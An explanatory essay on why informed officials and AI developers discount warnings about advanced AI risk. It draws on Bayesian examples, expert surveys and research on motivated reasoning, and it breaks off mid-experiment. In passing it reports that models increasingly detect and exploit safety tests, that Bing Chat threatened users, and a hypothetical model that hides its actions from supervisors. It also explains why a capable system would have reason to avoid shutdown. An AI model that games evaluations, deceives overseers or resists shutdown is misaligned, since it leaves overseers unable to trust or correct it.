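# Why informed actors discount warnings about advanced AI risk

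## What it means to discount a warning

A warning about advanced AI is a claim, made to someone able to act, that the technology could do serious harm and that acting now would reduce that harm. Researchers, company executives and campaigners have given such warnings to governments and AI companies for years. The gravest warnings are about human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over AI systems. Many recipients know the arguments well but have done little in response, and the reasons involve psychology and politics as much as computer science.

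In the best-known case, on 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories listed in the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) include the chief executives of three leading developers: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the world's two most cited computer scientists, also signed. According to the preamble to the Center's *Statement on AI Risk*, people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and the statement was meant to open up discussion and show how many experts shared that concern. It contained no request for a law or a halt, unlike an open letter of March 2023, whose signatories wanted laboratories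 to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months.

All three companies kept building more powerful systems. In April 2026 a university student complained in The Progressive that the rush to embrace AI had pushed the warning aside. The complaint is easy to understand when applied to governments, which ignore much of what experts tell them. The companies' behavior is harder to interpret, because their own leaders had signed the warning.

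Since 2023 there have been both warnings about advanced AI and partial responses to them. Amodei (2023) testified about the risks to a US Senate subcommittee that July, in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, and by the end of the year Britain and the United States had each founded an AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration rescinded President Biden's AI policy early in 2025, and in March 2026 it urged Congress to override state AI safety laws. In September 2026 two Anthropic researchers warned of human extinction. Reuters then reported in *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules* (2026) that growing numbers of lawmakers were calling for regulation, and OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models the same month. On 30 November Anthropic disclosed that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls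 for AI guardrails in new essay*), and OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. Two days later Senator Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency on the Senate floor.

### Four links between a warning and an action

An informed actor here is a policymaker or developer who has encountered the warning and could easily learn more. To discount a warning is to believe it less than the evidence for it warrants. Because discounting happens in a person's judgement, outsiders can't observe it directly and see only whether the person acts.

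A warning has to reach an actor, who then has to understand it, believe it and act on it. A failure at any of these four steps produces the same visible result. Helen Marsh, an invented official, runs the technology division of a national ministry. In March a group of scientists sends the ministry a report in which they argue that AI systems due within two years could escape their operators' control, and call for compulsory safety tests. By December Marsh has proposed no tests. Perhaps an assistant filed the report with the unsolicited post and she never saw it. Perhaps she read it, took "loss of control" to mean the kind of software fault that leads to car recalls, and forwarded it to the consumer protection office. She may have understood the argument and thought it far-fetched. Or she may have found it convincing and asked the ministry's lawyers for a draft bill, then set the draft aside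 when she learned that the minister would not take the political risk of backing it before an election.

In every version, the scientists receive the same polite letter and no bill appears in the public record. A journalist could write each time that Marsh had ignored the scientists and be roughly right, but that wouldn't explain why.

If the report never got past her assistant, Marsh was not an informed actor with respect to this warning. The first link can also break less obviously, when a person hears a warning many times without ever seeing the evidence for it. A one-sentence statement gives a conclusion and the names of those who hold it, so readers who want the argument have to look elsewhere.

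The second link is also weaker than it looks, even among people who follow the subject. Common Dreams, in *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026), reported that Anthropic was halting development of its most advanced models, when the company had only announced a delay of some weeks to one model. A reader who knew only that account would have misjudged how alarmed the company was, and might have trusted the next report less after learning the facts.

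Some suspected causes of neglect are older than the present AI industry. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, quote a list of them from Jason Matheny's 2007 paper on extinction risks of every kind. Matheny wrote that people may be bad at grasping very large losses and very small probabilities, and that they struggle to estimate the chance of an unprecedented event. Besides these difficulties with belief, his list includes obstacles to action. Policymakers may not plan beyond the current administration, and markets will not supply protection against extinction because a person who pays to reduce the risk gets no perceptible benefit. Matheny offered most of this as conjecture, and none of it is a finding about any particular official. Still, it is a reason to expect some neglect of AI risk even if nobody in the AI industry had anything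 to hide.

### How much a warning should change a belief

Saying that someone gave a warning too little weight requires some idea of the right weight. Probability theory provides this through Bayes' rule, which calculates how likely a claim is after new evidence from how likely it was before and how strong the evidence is.

Suppose that a village lies below an old earth dam, and that engineers know from long records that 2 in every 100 dams of this type have a hidden leak. Before any test, the odds that this one leaks are 2 to 98. These are the prior odds. A gauge in the dam wall sounds an alarm in 80 of every 100 leaking dams. Rain and burrowing animals also set it off in 10 of every 100 sound dams. The alarm is thus eight times as probable if the dam leaks as it is if the dam is sound, and this figure, 80 divided by 10, is the likelihood ratio. It measures the strength of the evidence.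 A ratio of 1 means that the alarm carries no information, and a ratio below 1 would count against a leak. When the alarm sounds, the keeper of the dam multiplies:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio = (2/98) × 8 = 16/98

Odds of 16 to 98 give a probability of 16/114, or about 14 per cent. Counting dams gives the same answer. Of 1,000 such dams, 20 leak, and the alarm goes off at 16 of them. It also goes off at 98 of the 980 that don't leak, so 16 of the 114 alarms are real.

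Suppose divers charge 30,000 euros for an inspection that is certain to find any leak in time to repair it cheaply, and an undetected leak does a million euros of damage. The inspection is worth its price whenever the probability of a leak exceeds 3 per cent. Before the alarm the probability was 2 per cent, so the keeper was right not to send the divers. After the alarm it is 14 per cent, so the keeper should send them, even though the dam is still very probably sound.

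A keeper who hears the alarm and leaves the estimate at 2 per cent is discounting the warning. One who says "it's probably nothing" may not be, because a leak is still unlikely at 14 per cent, but it would be a mistake not to send the divers for that reason. A colleague with good grounds for thinking the dam unusually solid, who had put the chance of a leak at 0.2 per cent, would reach about 1.6 per cent after the same alarm and would be right not to send the divers. That colleague and a keeper who sends the divers at 14 per cent disagree about the risk, but neither has mishandled the evidence. A keeper who reaches 14 per cent and wants to send the divers, but has no authority to spend the money, is not discounting the warning either.

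Evidence from people works in the same way as a gauge reading, except that nobody has tested how reliable the people are. The likelihood ratio of the 2023 statement depends on how much more likely its signatories were to sign if the risk was grave than if it was slight. *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (Los Angeles Times, 2023) raised the possibility that the warning was a marketing ploy. If executives would have signed in either case, because talk of world-ending power makes their product look impressive, their signatures have a ratio close to 1 and a lawmaker is right to disregard them. That suspicion applies less to a professor with no product to sell.

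Several hundred signatures are weaker evidence than several hundred independent alarms when the signatories have read the same papers and talked to the same colleagues. An alarm from a second gauge in the dam wall would multiply the odds of a leak by eight again, bringing the probability to about 57 per cent, but only if the gauge had its own sensor. If it shared the first gauge's sensor, it would add nothing. The signatures fall somewhere between these cases, and no one has a good way of saying where.

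### Disbelief and inaction

A dam keeper who has no budget for an inspection and one who dismisses a warning both leave the dam uninspected, but only the second is wrong about the dam's condition. Accounts of AI policy often confuse these two cases and infer from people's conduct that they cannot really believe in the danger.

Amodei's own explanation shows why the inference is unsafe. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that he entered the field in 2014 hoping to speed up medical research, and was working on the risks by 2016. He argues that the chance of disaster depends on how carefully developers train, test and restrain their systems, rather than being fixed, so a careful company can lower it by taking part. He calls a halt "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first and because the benefits are great, but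 adds that Anthropic would stop if he came to think that nobody could build AI safely. A person can believe all of this and accept every word of the 2023 statement. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November 2026, takes a similar position. In it, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman base both the case for continuing to build AI and the case for limiting it on the belief that people should stay in control.

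These are self-reports by people who have much to gain from concluding that they should carry on. Anthropic had made its stock market debut less than two weeks before Amodei's essay appeared. The essay shows that believing in the risk is logically compatible with continuing to build. Readers cannot tell from Amodei's account alone whether the belief led him to the strategy or the strategy made certain beliefs comfortable to hold.

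Governments also have reasons for inaction other than disbelieving the warnings. President Trump has repeatedly argued that regulation could make the United States lose its lead over China, as McQue (2026) recounts in *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats*. Someone could make that argument however dangerous they thought AI was. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei blames inaction on how slowly political institutions move.

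People can also support precautions without being sure that a warning is right. In his December speech, Sanders granted that his critics might turn out to be right about AI developing safely but said he would still rather take precautions, according to IBTimes UK's *Bernie Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'*. Researchers expressed similar views in a 2016 survey cited by Critch and Krueger. Respondents, who were authors at a leading machine-learning conference, considered what would follow once machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median respondent put the probability of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction, at 5 per cent. Still, 48 per cent wanted society to give research on reducing the risks of AI a higher priority than it had, and only 12 per cent wanted less of it.

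### What the question leaves open

Asking why people discount a warning does not assume that the warning is true. In everyday speech, people can discount a false or exaggerated warning, and they should. The sense used here is narrower and excludes giving little weight to weak evidence. Some experts think the evidence for extinction risk is weak. Meta's leaders did not sign the 2023 statement, and Yann LeCun, then the company's chief AI scientist, has argued that superintelligent machines would have no intrinsic desire to preserve themselves. An official who has studied both sides and agrees with LeCun may have weighed the evidence correctly.

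Whether someone doubted a warning unreasonably depends on the evidence available at the time, regardless of what happened later. Most dams are intact when their alarms sound, but that does not excuse a keeper who gave the alarm no weight. Likewise, an AI disaster would not prove that everyone who doubted the warnings did so unreasonably.

Two explanations of this inaction dominate the discussion. The missing-evidence explanation is that informed actors fail to act because convincing evidence does not exist, or because they have not received or understood it. The motivated-avoidance explanation is that they do not seek, accept or dwell on the evidence because believing it would be painful or against their interests.

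There are other explanations besides these two. Officials and developers may have weighed the evidence competently and reached another conclusion, which is reasoned disagreement, or they may distrust the people who bring the warning. They may believe the warning but feel unable to act alone, because a competitor or a rival country would carry on without them. Or they may have too much else to attend to. More than one of these can be true of the same person, and Helen Marsh's empty legislative record is consistent with all of them. The explanations differ in what would get her to act. A better study would help if she lacks evidence, but not if she has already drafted a bill and hasn't introduced it.

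## The missing-evidence account

Someone who explains Helen Marsh's inaction by missing evidence is making four claims:

1. Marsh would act if she believed the danger was real.
2. She does not believe it.
3. What she lacks is evidence.
4. Giving her the evidence would therefore lead her to act.

This account is generous, since nobody in it has behaved badly and the remedy is obvious. But the fourth claim follows from the other three only if evidence is the only thing missing. If Marsh also distrusts the scientists who offer the evidence, a better report would not persuade her. The first claim can also be false. Dario Amodei says he believes the danger is real, and his company keeps building AI.

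The remedy depends on why the evidence is missing. If nobody has done the research, funding it can supply the evidence. If a report exists, the people it was meant for may need a briefing because they never received it, or a clearer explanation because they misunderstood it.

### Evidence that nobody has yet

No one can study how AI systems far more capable than today's behave, because no one has built them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) surveys the science on AI risks. Governments called for the survey at a 2023 summit in Britain, and more than 100 experts contributed. It reports robust evidence for some risks, such as harm from AI-generated media, which criminals use for fraud and blackmail. For risks from future systems, it has to rely on modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theoretical analysis.

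Loss of control, one of those future risks, covers scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear way of regaining it. Using research published before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues judged that systems at the time were not capable of this but were improving at relevant skills, such as working autonomously. If an official had asked early in 2026 for proof that AI could permanently escape its operators, nobody could have provided it.

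Policymakers face what Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma. AI capabilities change quickly, while researchers need time to collect and assess evidence about their effects. If policymakers act too early, they may adopt ineffective or even harmful rules that can become entrenched, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed.

Time alone may not resolve the dilemma. Developers test models for dangerous abilities before release, but models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. A test that finds no dangerous abilities is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it used to be. Developers also have commercial reasons to withhold some of what they know.

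Still, some companies have acted without conclusive evidence. In 2025 several developers could not rule out that their new models would help novices make biological weapons, and they released the models with additional safeguards. Extra safeguards cost a company much less than a cancelled release, so it took less evidence to justify them.

### When it pays to wait

Suppose Marsh is considering a safety rule that would cost her country 10 billion euros and would fully prevent the disaster the scientists describe. She puts the probability that the danger is real at 15 per cent. If it is real and nobody prevents it, the damage will be 100 billion euros. In a year, a study will settle whether the danger is real.

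If Marsh acts now, the cost is 10 whether or not the danger is real. If she waits, there is an 85 per cent chance that the study finds no danger and she pays nothing. In the other 15 per cent of cases, the outcome depends on whether the disaster or the study comes first. Suppose that a real danger has a 30 per cent chance of striking before the study is ready, at a cost of 100. Otherwise the study arrives in time, Marsh adopts the rule and the cost is 10. In billions of euros:

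expected cost of waiting = 0.15 × (0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 10) = 0.15 × 37 = 5.55

Waiting is cheaper than acting, so Marsh should wait. If the disaster has an 80 per cent chance of coming first, the sum changes:

expected cost of waiting = 0.15 × (0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 10) = 0.15 × 82 = 12.3

In this case she should act at once. The two options are equally good when the chance that the disaster comes first is about 63 per cent.

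Marsh thinks the danger is equally probable in both cases, which differ only in whether the study would finish before the disaster. An observer who sees her wait therefore can't infer that she has given the warning too little weight. Two people who agree that the probability is 15 per cent may still disagree about whether to act because they disagree about how much time is left.

The case for waiting is also much weaker for the gravest warnings. If the damage were 1,000 instead of 100, waiting would cost about 46 even with only a 30 per cent chance that the disaster comes first. However, the example assumes that Marsh already knows how to write a rule that works. If a rule written now would prevent only half the damage, acting now would cost 10 plus 0.15 × 50, or 17.5. Waiting for a study that shows her how to write a better rule would then cost less, even with an 80 per cent chance that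 the disaster comes first. Much of the argument about AI regulation is about how much time is left and how well an early rule would work, and nobody has measured either.

### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill requiring developers of the most expensive AI models to write safety plans, undergo audits and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable damage. Zoe Lofgren and other Californian members of Congress objected in a letter to Governor Gavin Newsom. They wrote that there was "little scientific evidence" of advanced models causing harm on that scale (quoted in Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025, *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*).

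Newsom vetoed the bill that September, writing in the *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024) that any Californian approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science." He agreed with the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, that the state should not wait for a major catastrophe (Engadget, *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*). But he thought the bill lacked an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI, meaning a study of where its capabilities were heading. In a California State Senate press release, Wiener rejected any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis. The two men therefore disagreed about whether the available forecasts and test results were good enough to act on.

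Newsom asked three academics to advise him on how to govern the technology. The resulting study, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), takes a broad view of what counts as evidence. The science of testing AI is too immature to require randomized trials, as medical regulators often can, so the report also accepts modelling, simulation, historical comparison and adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. It urges policymakers to consider predicted harms as well as observed ones. It also recommends rules that would generate better evidence, such as whistleblower protection, outside assessment and a system for reporting harmful incidents.

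Casper and colleagues criticize an earlier article in which Bommasani and 16 co-authors asked for a high standard of evidence before governments adopted "highly committal" policies. A government that imposes expensive restrictions based on a guess may stifle useful technology or spend its effort on the wrong danger.

Casper and colleagues reply that demanding too much evidence before acting can stop the evidence from being gathered. Companies hold most of the relevant information and have reasons not to write it down. One guide for companies warns that an engineer's email to a supervisor about a possible design fault may later be used in court by an opposing lawyer. An engineer who heeds that warning leaves no record for officials to find. Harms that are easy to measure also get more study than subtle ones. A record of safe operation can also be misleading. The space shuttle Challenger had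 flown nine times before it was destroyed during a launch.

Casper and colleagues base their solution on a distinction between substantive and process regulation. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, like a ban on a food ingredient. Process rules govern how they do it, like a requirement to print nutrition facts. Casper and colleagues accept that ignorance can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules at once, because developers who must register models, assess risks and report incidents will produce the information that officials lack. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had adopted 14 of 15 such measures at least in part, while the United States had adopted one, an AI safety institute.

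Suppose the study Marsh is waiting for will never happen unless companies have to report incidents, and a reporting rule costs 1. Without that rule, waiting has an expected cost of 0.15 × 100, or 15, because no evidence will arrive to warn her. With the rule, if the disaster has a 30 per cent chance of coming before the evidence, waiting has an expected cost of 1 plus 5.55, or 6.55, which is less than the full safety rule's cost of 10. If that chance is 80 per cent, the total rises to 13.3, and she should impose the full rule immediately.

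Casper and colleagues answer two objections. The first is that their measures would burden developers, and they reply that the leading companies have already promised to take the most demanding ones. The second is that reporting duties would lead to heavier regulation later. They reply that this would happen only if the reports persuaded lawmakers, which is the purpose of evidence. Both replies are reasonable but somewhat understate the difficulties. Independent assessment requires skilled staff and access to company secrets, and a government without its own experts may learn little from the documents it receives. Incident reports would also leave many questions unanswered about systems that no one has built.

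Casper and colleagues also suspect that some people ask for evidence in order to delay. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies did this for decades, and S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, later wrote that a demand for scientific proof "is always a formula for inaction and delay." "Always" is too strong, because Marsh is right to wait when the study is likely to come first. But someone who sincerely wants more evidence should be willing to support reporting rules that would produce it, unless they object to those rules for another reason. Bommasani and colleagues do support such rules, so their remaining disagreement with Casper and colleagues is mostly about how much evidence to require before imposing costly substantive rules.

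### Evidence that has not reached officials

Some evidence exists, but officials can't see it. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, a chatbot that sometimes threatened its users. According to Casper and colleagues, Microsoft dealt with the faults but never published a report on the incident. Officials therefore had no way to learn which technical and managerial choices had led to the behavior, though people inside the company could have found out.

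It may be more common that nobody has warned officials at all. Gabriel Alfour argues this in his February 2026 essay *The spectre haunting the AI safety community*. He devised the lobbying plan of ControlAI, which campaigns for binding rules against superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He divides the group's work into getting attention, giving information, persuading and prompting action. In his experience persuasion is the easiest step, but he writes that most organizations treat it as the hard part, so they worry about seeming respectable and avoid mentioning extinction. Most lawmakers he meets, he says, have never heard of the risk, and once they hear of it they care, because they want to stay alive. He cites the 112 British lawmakers who by then had backed ControlAI's campaign, although readers of his essay disputed how much that support meant.

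Alfour uses "persuasion" to mean getting people to care, but one reader objected that the word usually means convincing them that something is true. Almost everyone cares about human extinction, but that doesn't mean they will believe AI could cause it. Alfour most often shares the 2023 extinction statement, which gives no reasons. Another reader pointed out that a politician risks little by signing a vague statement. People would need to accept the reasoning behind the warning before they supported a law that stops others from making a great deal of money.

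*The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026), by the head of CeSIA, a French think tank, makes a similar claim about senior policymakers. It estimates that most of the world's 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic AI risk. The estimate rests largely on personal experience, and the essay warns readers to discount it because CeSIA's own work consists of having such conversations. The essay also reports that, of 1,534 written submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI, 518 contained the word "cyber", 15 contained "superintelligence" and one contained "takeover". These counts are crude, since a submission can describe a loss of control without using any of those terms, but officials who relied on these documents would have read very little about loss of control.

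If Alfour and the head of CeSIA are right, many of the officials who seem to ignore the warning are uninformed, so they are not discounting it. The argument explains less about people who have heard the warning. The head of CeSIA acknowledges that some policymakers dismissed the risk after discussing it, and the chief executives who signed the 2023 statement would learn hardly anything new from Alfour's briefings.

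### Experts who do not know the arguments

Even AI specialists can be unfamiliar with the reasoning behind the warning. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey emailed to 1,090 of them, most of whom had papers at a leading machine-learning conference. Of the 111 who took part, about two-thirds were academics, 16 per cent worked in industry and 9 per cent were AI safety researchers. Field asked how well they knew several concepts from the safety literature.

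One of these was instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals give a capable system the same intermediate aims. A machine built to cure a disease and one built to win at chess both have a reason to avoid being switched off, because neither can succeed once it is off. Much of the case for taking loss of control seriously depends on this idea. Yet 63 per cent of respondents had never heard of it or knew only the name, and 21 per cent knew it fairly well or better. (Field's abstract gives 21 per cent as the share who had "heard of" the concept, which understates how many had.) The alignment problem, the challenge of making AI systems reliably pursue human values and interests, was more familiar, and 47 per cent knew it fairly well or better.

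Respondents who knew the concepts tended to be more worried. The better they knew instrumental convergence, the less they agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts statistically for about 5 per cent of the variation in answers. The difference looks larger for scalable oversight (methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors). Of those who knew it well, 15 per cent agreed that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, against 41 per cent of the rest, but that 15 per cent is roughly four people out of only about 25.

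Field suggests that skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. That would fit the missing-evidence account, but his correlation between familiarity and worry doesn't establish it. Worry could come first, since researchers who already fear AI have a reason to read about its dangers and will learn the terms as they do. The safety researchers in the sample are an extreme case, since they chose a career in the subject and most came through the fellowship program that funded the survey. They know the terms and are worried, so including them would strengthen the correlation even if familiarity had no effect on anyone's opinion. Only about one in ten of the people he emailed responded, and they may differ from those who did not.

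The survey also measured knowledge of terms, which is a poor substitute for knowledge of the arguments. Only 21 per cent of respondents knew the term "instrumental convergence" well, but 51 per cent agreed that sufficiently advanced AI would develop drives toward self-preservation and control. Many evidently accepted much of the idea without knowing its name.

Skeptics could also use Field's reasoning against the worried. He found that the most concerned respondents knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning than the others did. If lower familiarity showed that a view came from ignorance, this finding would count against the worried, just as the other finding counts against the unworried.

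### Whether information changes minds

Even if ignorance causes unconcern, teaching people might not make them concerned. Scholars of science communication have debated the information deficit model for decades. It holds that people reject scientific claims because they lack knowledge and will accept them once they have it. *Science Knowledge and Attitudes across Cultures* (Allum, Sturgis and colleagues, 2008) combined 193 surveys from 40 countries and found that people who knew more science tended to view it more favorably, but the relationship was weak.

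Climate change provides the best-known counterexample. For *The Polarizing Impact of Science Literacy and Numeracy on Perceived Climate Change Risks* (2012), Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, and colleagues surveyed 1,540 American adults, measuring their knowledge of basic science, skill with numbers and concern about climate change. On the deficit model, people who scored higher should have worried more. Overall, they worried very slightly less, with correlations of −0.05 for scientific knowledge and −0.09 for numerical skill. As scores rose, concern rose a little among people with egalitarian and communal values but fell among those who favored hierarchy and individualism, so the two groups disagreed most among their highest scorers. Kahan attributed this to people using their abilities to defend the view that prevails in their own group.

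Later researchers have disputed both the finding's scope and its explanation. A quiz on basic science does not test whether someone understands climate change. Shi, Visschers and colleagues (2016), in *Knowledge as a Driver of Public Perceptions about Climate Change Reassessed*, surveyed people in six countries and found that those who knew more about the causes of climate change were more concerned, even after allowing for their values. Knowledge of the physical aspects of climate change showed no such link. Field's results look similar. His respondents worried more if they knew the arguments about AI risk and slightly less if they knew more machine learning. Specific knowledge may affect concern where general competence does not, although neither survey can show whether knowledge raises concern or concern leads people to learn more.

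In *Scientific Agreement Can Neutralize Politicization of Facts* (2018), van der Linden, Leiserowitz and Maibach told some of 6,301 Americans that 97 per cent of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. Liberals and conservatives both raised their estimates of scientific agreement, and the gap between the two groups' estimates narrowed. Kahan had already criticized an earlier experiment by the same group, arguing that people who learned of the consensus did not become measurably more supportive of climate policy. The 2023 AI statement had no comparable figure to report, because AI experts have reached no such consensus.

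Druckman and McGrath (2019) point out in *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning in Climate Change Preference Formation* that two people who both want the truth but trust different sources will also draw different conclusions from the same information. Kahan's pattern therefore does not prove that his respondents were protecting a belief. It does show that more knowledge need not bring agreement, whether the reason is group loyalty or trust in different sources.

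The step from belief to action is also uncertain. In *Meta-analyses of the Determinants and Outcomes of Belief in Climate Change*, Hornsey, Harris and colleagues (2016) combined studies from 56 countries and found that people who believed in climate change were only somewhat more likely to act on it. Belief was more strongly linked to what people said they were willing to do. Most of this research concerns members of the public, whose individual choices barely affect the climate. A minister's decision can have a large effect, which might give her a better reason to act on what she learns, but she also faces political risks that a survey respondent does not.

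In a small experiment of this kind, Field randomly assigned AI experts to read one of four short passages. One was by Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher, on aligning AI with human aims, and another was a magazine article that did not mention extinction. The experts gave their opinions before and after reading. They became slightly more concerned on average, but the changes were too small to distinguish from chance, and the alarming passages had much the same effect as the magazine article.

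This result is weaker evidence against the deficit model than it appears. Only 87 people got past the reading stage, about 22 for each passage, and they read for less than five minutes. The head of CeSIA thinks officials need to hear a warning many times from independent people, and cites a study in which ten-minute doorstep conversations shifted attitudes by about 0.08 standard deviations. Field would have needed about 2,500 readers for each passage to reliably detect an effect that small.

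## Motivated avoidance and how it works

The missing-evidence account assumes that people want the evidence. If Helen Marsh is avoiding it, a better report may achieve little, because she has a reason not to read it or to find fault with it.

### Four ways to avoid a warning

Imagine an outside laboratory tests an AI company's new model and finds that it sometimes hides what it is doing from its supervisors. A month before the planned launch, the laboratory sends its report to four of the company's managers.

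The simplest form of avoidance is not looking at the information. For example, a head of product might guess what a report on a model's risks contains and not open it until the model is on sale.

The head of research reads the report closely. He objects that the testers used an artificial set-up and ran it only 200 times, and concludes that they have proved nothing. A month earlier, he accepted a reassuring report with the same set-up and number of runs. Both objections are fair, but he is weighing the evidence selectively because he raises them only against bad news.

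In *States of Denial* (2001), a book about how people live with knowledge of atrocities and suffering, the sociologist Stanley Cohen used the term "implicatory denial" for admitting the facts but not the moral or practical consequences that would normally follow. An example is a chief executive who accepts every finding about deceptive AI and tells interviewers it is one of the gravest problems of the age, but never asks himself whether he should postpone a launch. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021), a survey of objections to the idea that AI is dangerous, also counts it as denial when people accept the science but do not act on it. This definition is too broad, because someone who accepts the science may have considered acting and found a reason not to. Dario Amodei gives such reasons at length. A critic who thinks they are rationalizations is accusing him of selective weighing rather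 than implicatory denial.

The company's lawyer asks the laboratory to present its findings aloud and tells the staff not to discuss them by email. Everyone at the meeting knows about the problem, but a regulator who searched the company's files would find no sign that anyone did. Casper and colleagues criticize legal advice to engineers that works in the same way. The company's lawyer has kept the organization ignorant so that nobody can blame it, though she may have no false beliefs herself. The people she leaves misinformed are regulators, directors and whoever later replaces those at the meeting.

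Officials can do all of this too. Marsh could postpone a briefing until after the budget, or hold alarming studies to a higher standard of proof than reassuring ones. She could give speeches about the danger while leaving her ministry's plans unchanged, or ask her advisers to keep their worst forecasts out of the file.

### When it pays not to know

Economists have traditionally held that information is valuable only because it leads to better decisions. On that view, nobody should refuse free information unless ignorance brings a strategic advantage, since people can always ignore what they learn. Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein (2017), in *Information Avoidance*, review many cases in which people refuse it anyway. In one experiment, researchers offered participants tests for two incurable herpes viruses. Five per cent gave up 10 dollars to avoid learning their result for the first virus,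 and 16 per cent did so for the second, which most participants considered more serious. Golman and colleagues explain that people make such choices because beliefs can be pleasant or painful in themselves.

Fear is only one reason for staying uninformed. Another study they review covered more than 2,200 people at high risk of HIV. Of those who had taken a test, 18 per cent never came back for the result, and 23 per cent of these said they had been afraid to. By their own account, fear kept away only about 4 per cent of those tested.

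A simple calculation shows when a person would turn down free information about AI. A laboratory offers Tomas Lind, an invented executive, a free and perfectly accurate test of whether his company's main model has a dangerous flaw. He thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that it does. If the result is bad, merely knowing it will cost him 10, in lost sleep, painful board meetings and legal exposure. He can then try to repair the flaw. A successful repair saves him 30, and the repair succeeds with probability *q*. A good result changes nothing. The test is therefore worth

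value of looking = 0.2 × (30*q* − 10)

If Lind thinks a repair has an even chance of working, *q* is 0.5 and the value is 0.2 × 5, or +1, so he takes the test. If he thinks a repair would work only one time in five, the value is 0.2 × (6 − 10), or −0.8, and he declines. Taking the test and declining it are equally good when *q* is one third. The evidence for a flaw and the quality of the test are the same in each case, and only efficacy, his belief that he could do something useful about a bad result, changes.

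A stronger warning can make Lind more reluctant to look. If new evidence raises his estimate of the chance of a flaw from 20 to 40 per cent and *q* stays at 0.2, the value of looking falls from −0.8 to −1.6, because he is now twice as likely to receive news that he can do little about.

When Lind declines the test, he still puts the danger at 20 per cent, which is the right figure given what he knows. He is avoiding information that might call for a much higher figure, which is not, strictly speaking, discounting. His calculation also leaves out losses to the public. If a repair would spare the public a further loss of 300, the test would be worth 0.2 × (0.2 × 330 − 10), or 11.2, to Lind and the public together, even with the poorer chance of a repair, so a regulator would want him to take it.

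### Reasoning toward a conclusion

People who have looked at the evidence can still avoid an unwelcome conclusion by how they reason about it. *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) distinguishes the wish to reach an accurate conclusion from the wish to reach a particular one. People with the second wish still try to build a case that would persuade a neutral observer, so they search their memory for facts and rules that support the conclusion they want. They feel objective because the facts they find may all be true, and they don't notice that a different wish would have led them to remember different facts.

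Kunda argues that people have to accept an unwelcome conclusion when they cannot build a respectable case against it. Wishes should therefore influence belief most where the evidence is thin or mixed, as it is for loss of control over AI. This connects the two main explanations of inaction, a shortage of evidence and motivated reasoning. Better evidence would make motivated reasoning harder, even for someone who does not want to be convinced.

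Psychologists disputed for decades whether wishes affect reasoning at all. In the 1970s, critics pointed out that they could explain every supposed case without motives. A student who blames a poor mark on an unfair exam may be protecting her pride, or she may have done well in the past and reasonably think the exam was probably unfair.

An experiment by Babcock and colleagues, which Golman and colleagues describe, comes close to separating the two. Participants read the papers of a legal case, predicted the judge's ruling and then tried to negotiate a settlement as plaintiff or defendant. The researchers paid them for accurate predictions. Some participants learned their side before reading the papers, and others afterwards. Those who knew their side while reading made far more biased predictions and more often failed to settle, which cost them money. Everyone had read the same papers, so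 differences in information could not explain the result.

People also reason better when they expect to have to defend their conclusions. In experiments by Philip Tetlock that Kunda reviews, participants who expected to justify their judgements to others were less swayed by whichever evidence came first. This worked only if Tetlock told them before they saw the evidence, apparently because those told afterwards had already taken it in carelessly. If the same is true of officials, a minister who first learns at a parliamentary inquiry that she must explain her reading of a report will not have read it any more carefully.

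### Experiments on willful ignorance

Avoiding bad news about oneself is different from avoiding news about the harm one does to others. In 2007 Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Xi Jason Kuang published what became the standard experiment on the second kind of avoidance. A participant chooses to receive either $6 or $5. In the open version, she knows that taking $6 leaves a stranger with $1 and that taking $5 leaves the stranger with $5. In the hidden version, her own payments are the same, but the stranger's may be swapped, which would make taking $6 best for both of them. She can click a button to find out whether they are swapped, for free.

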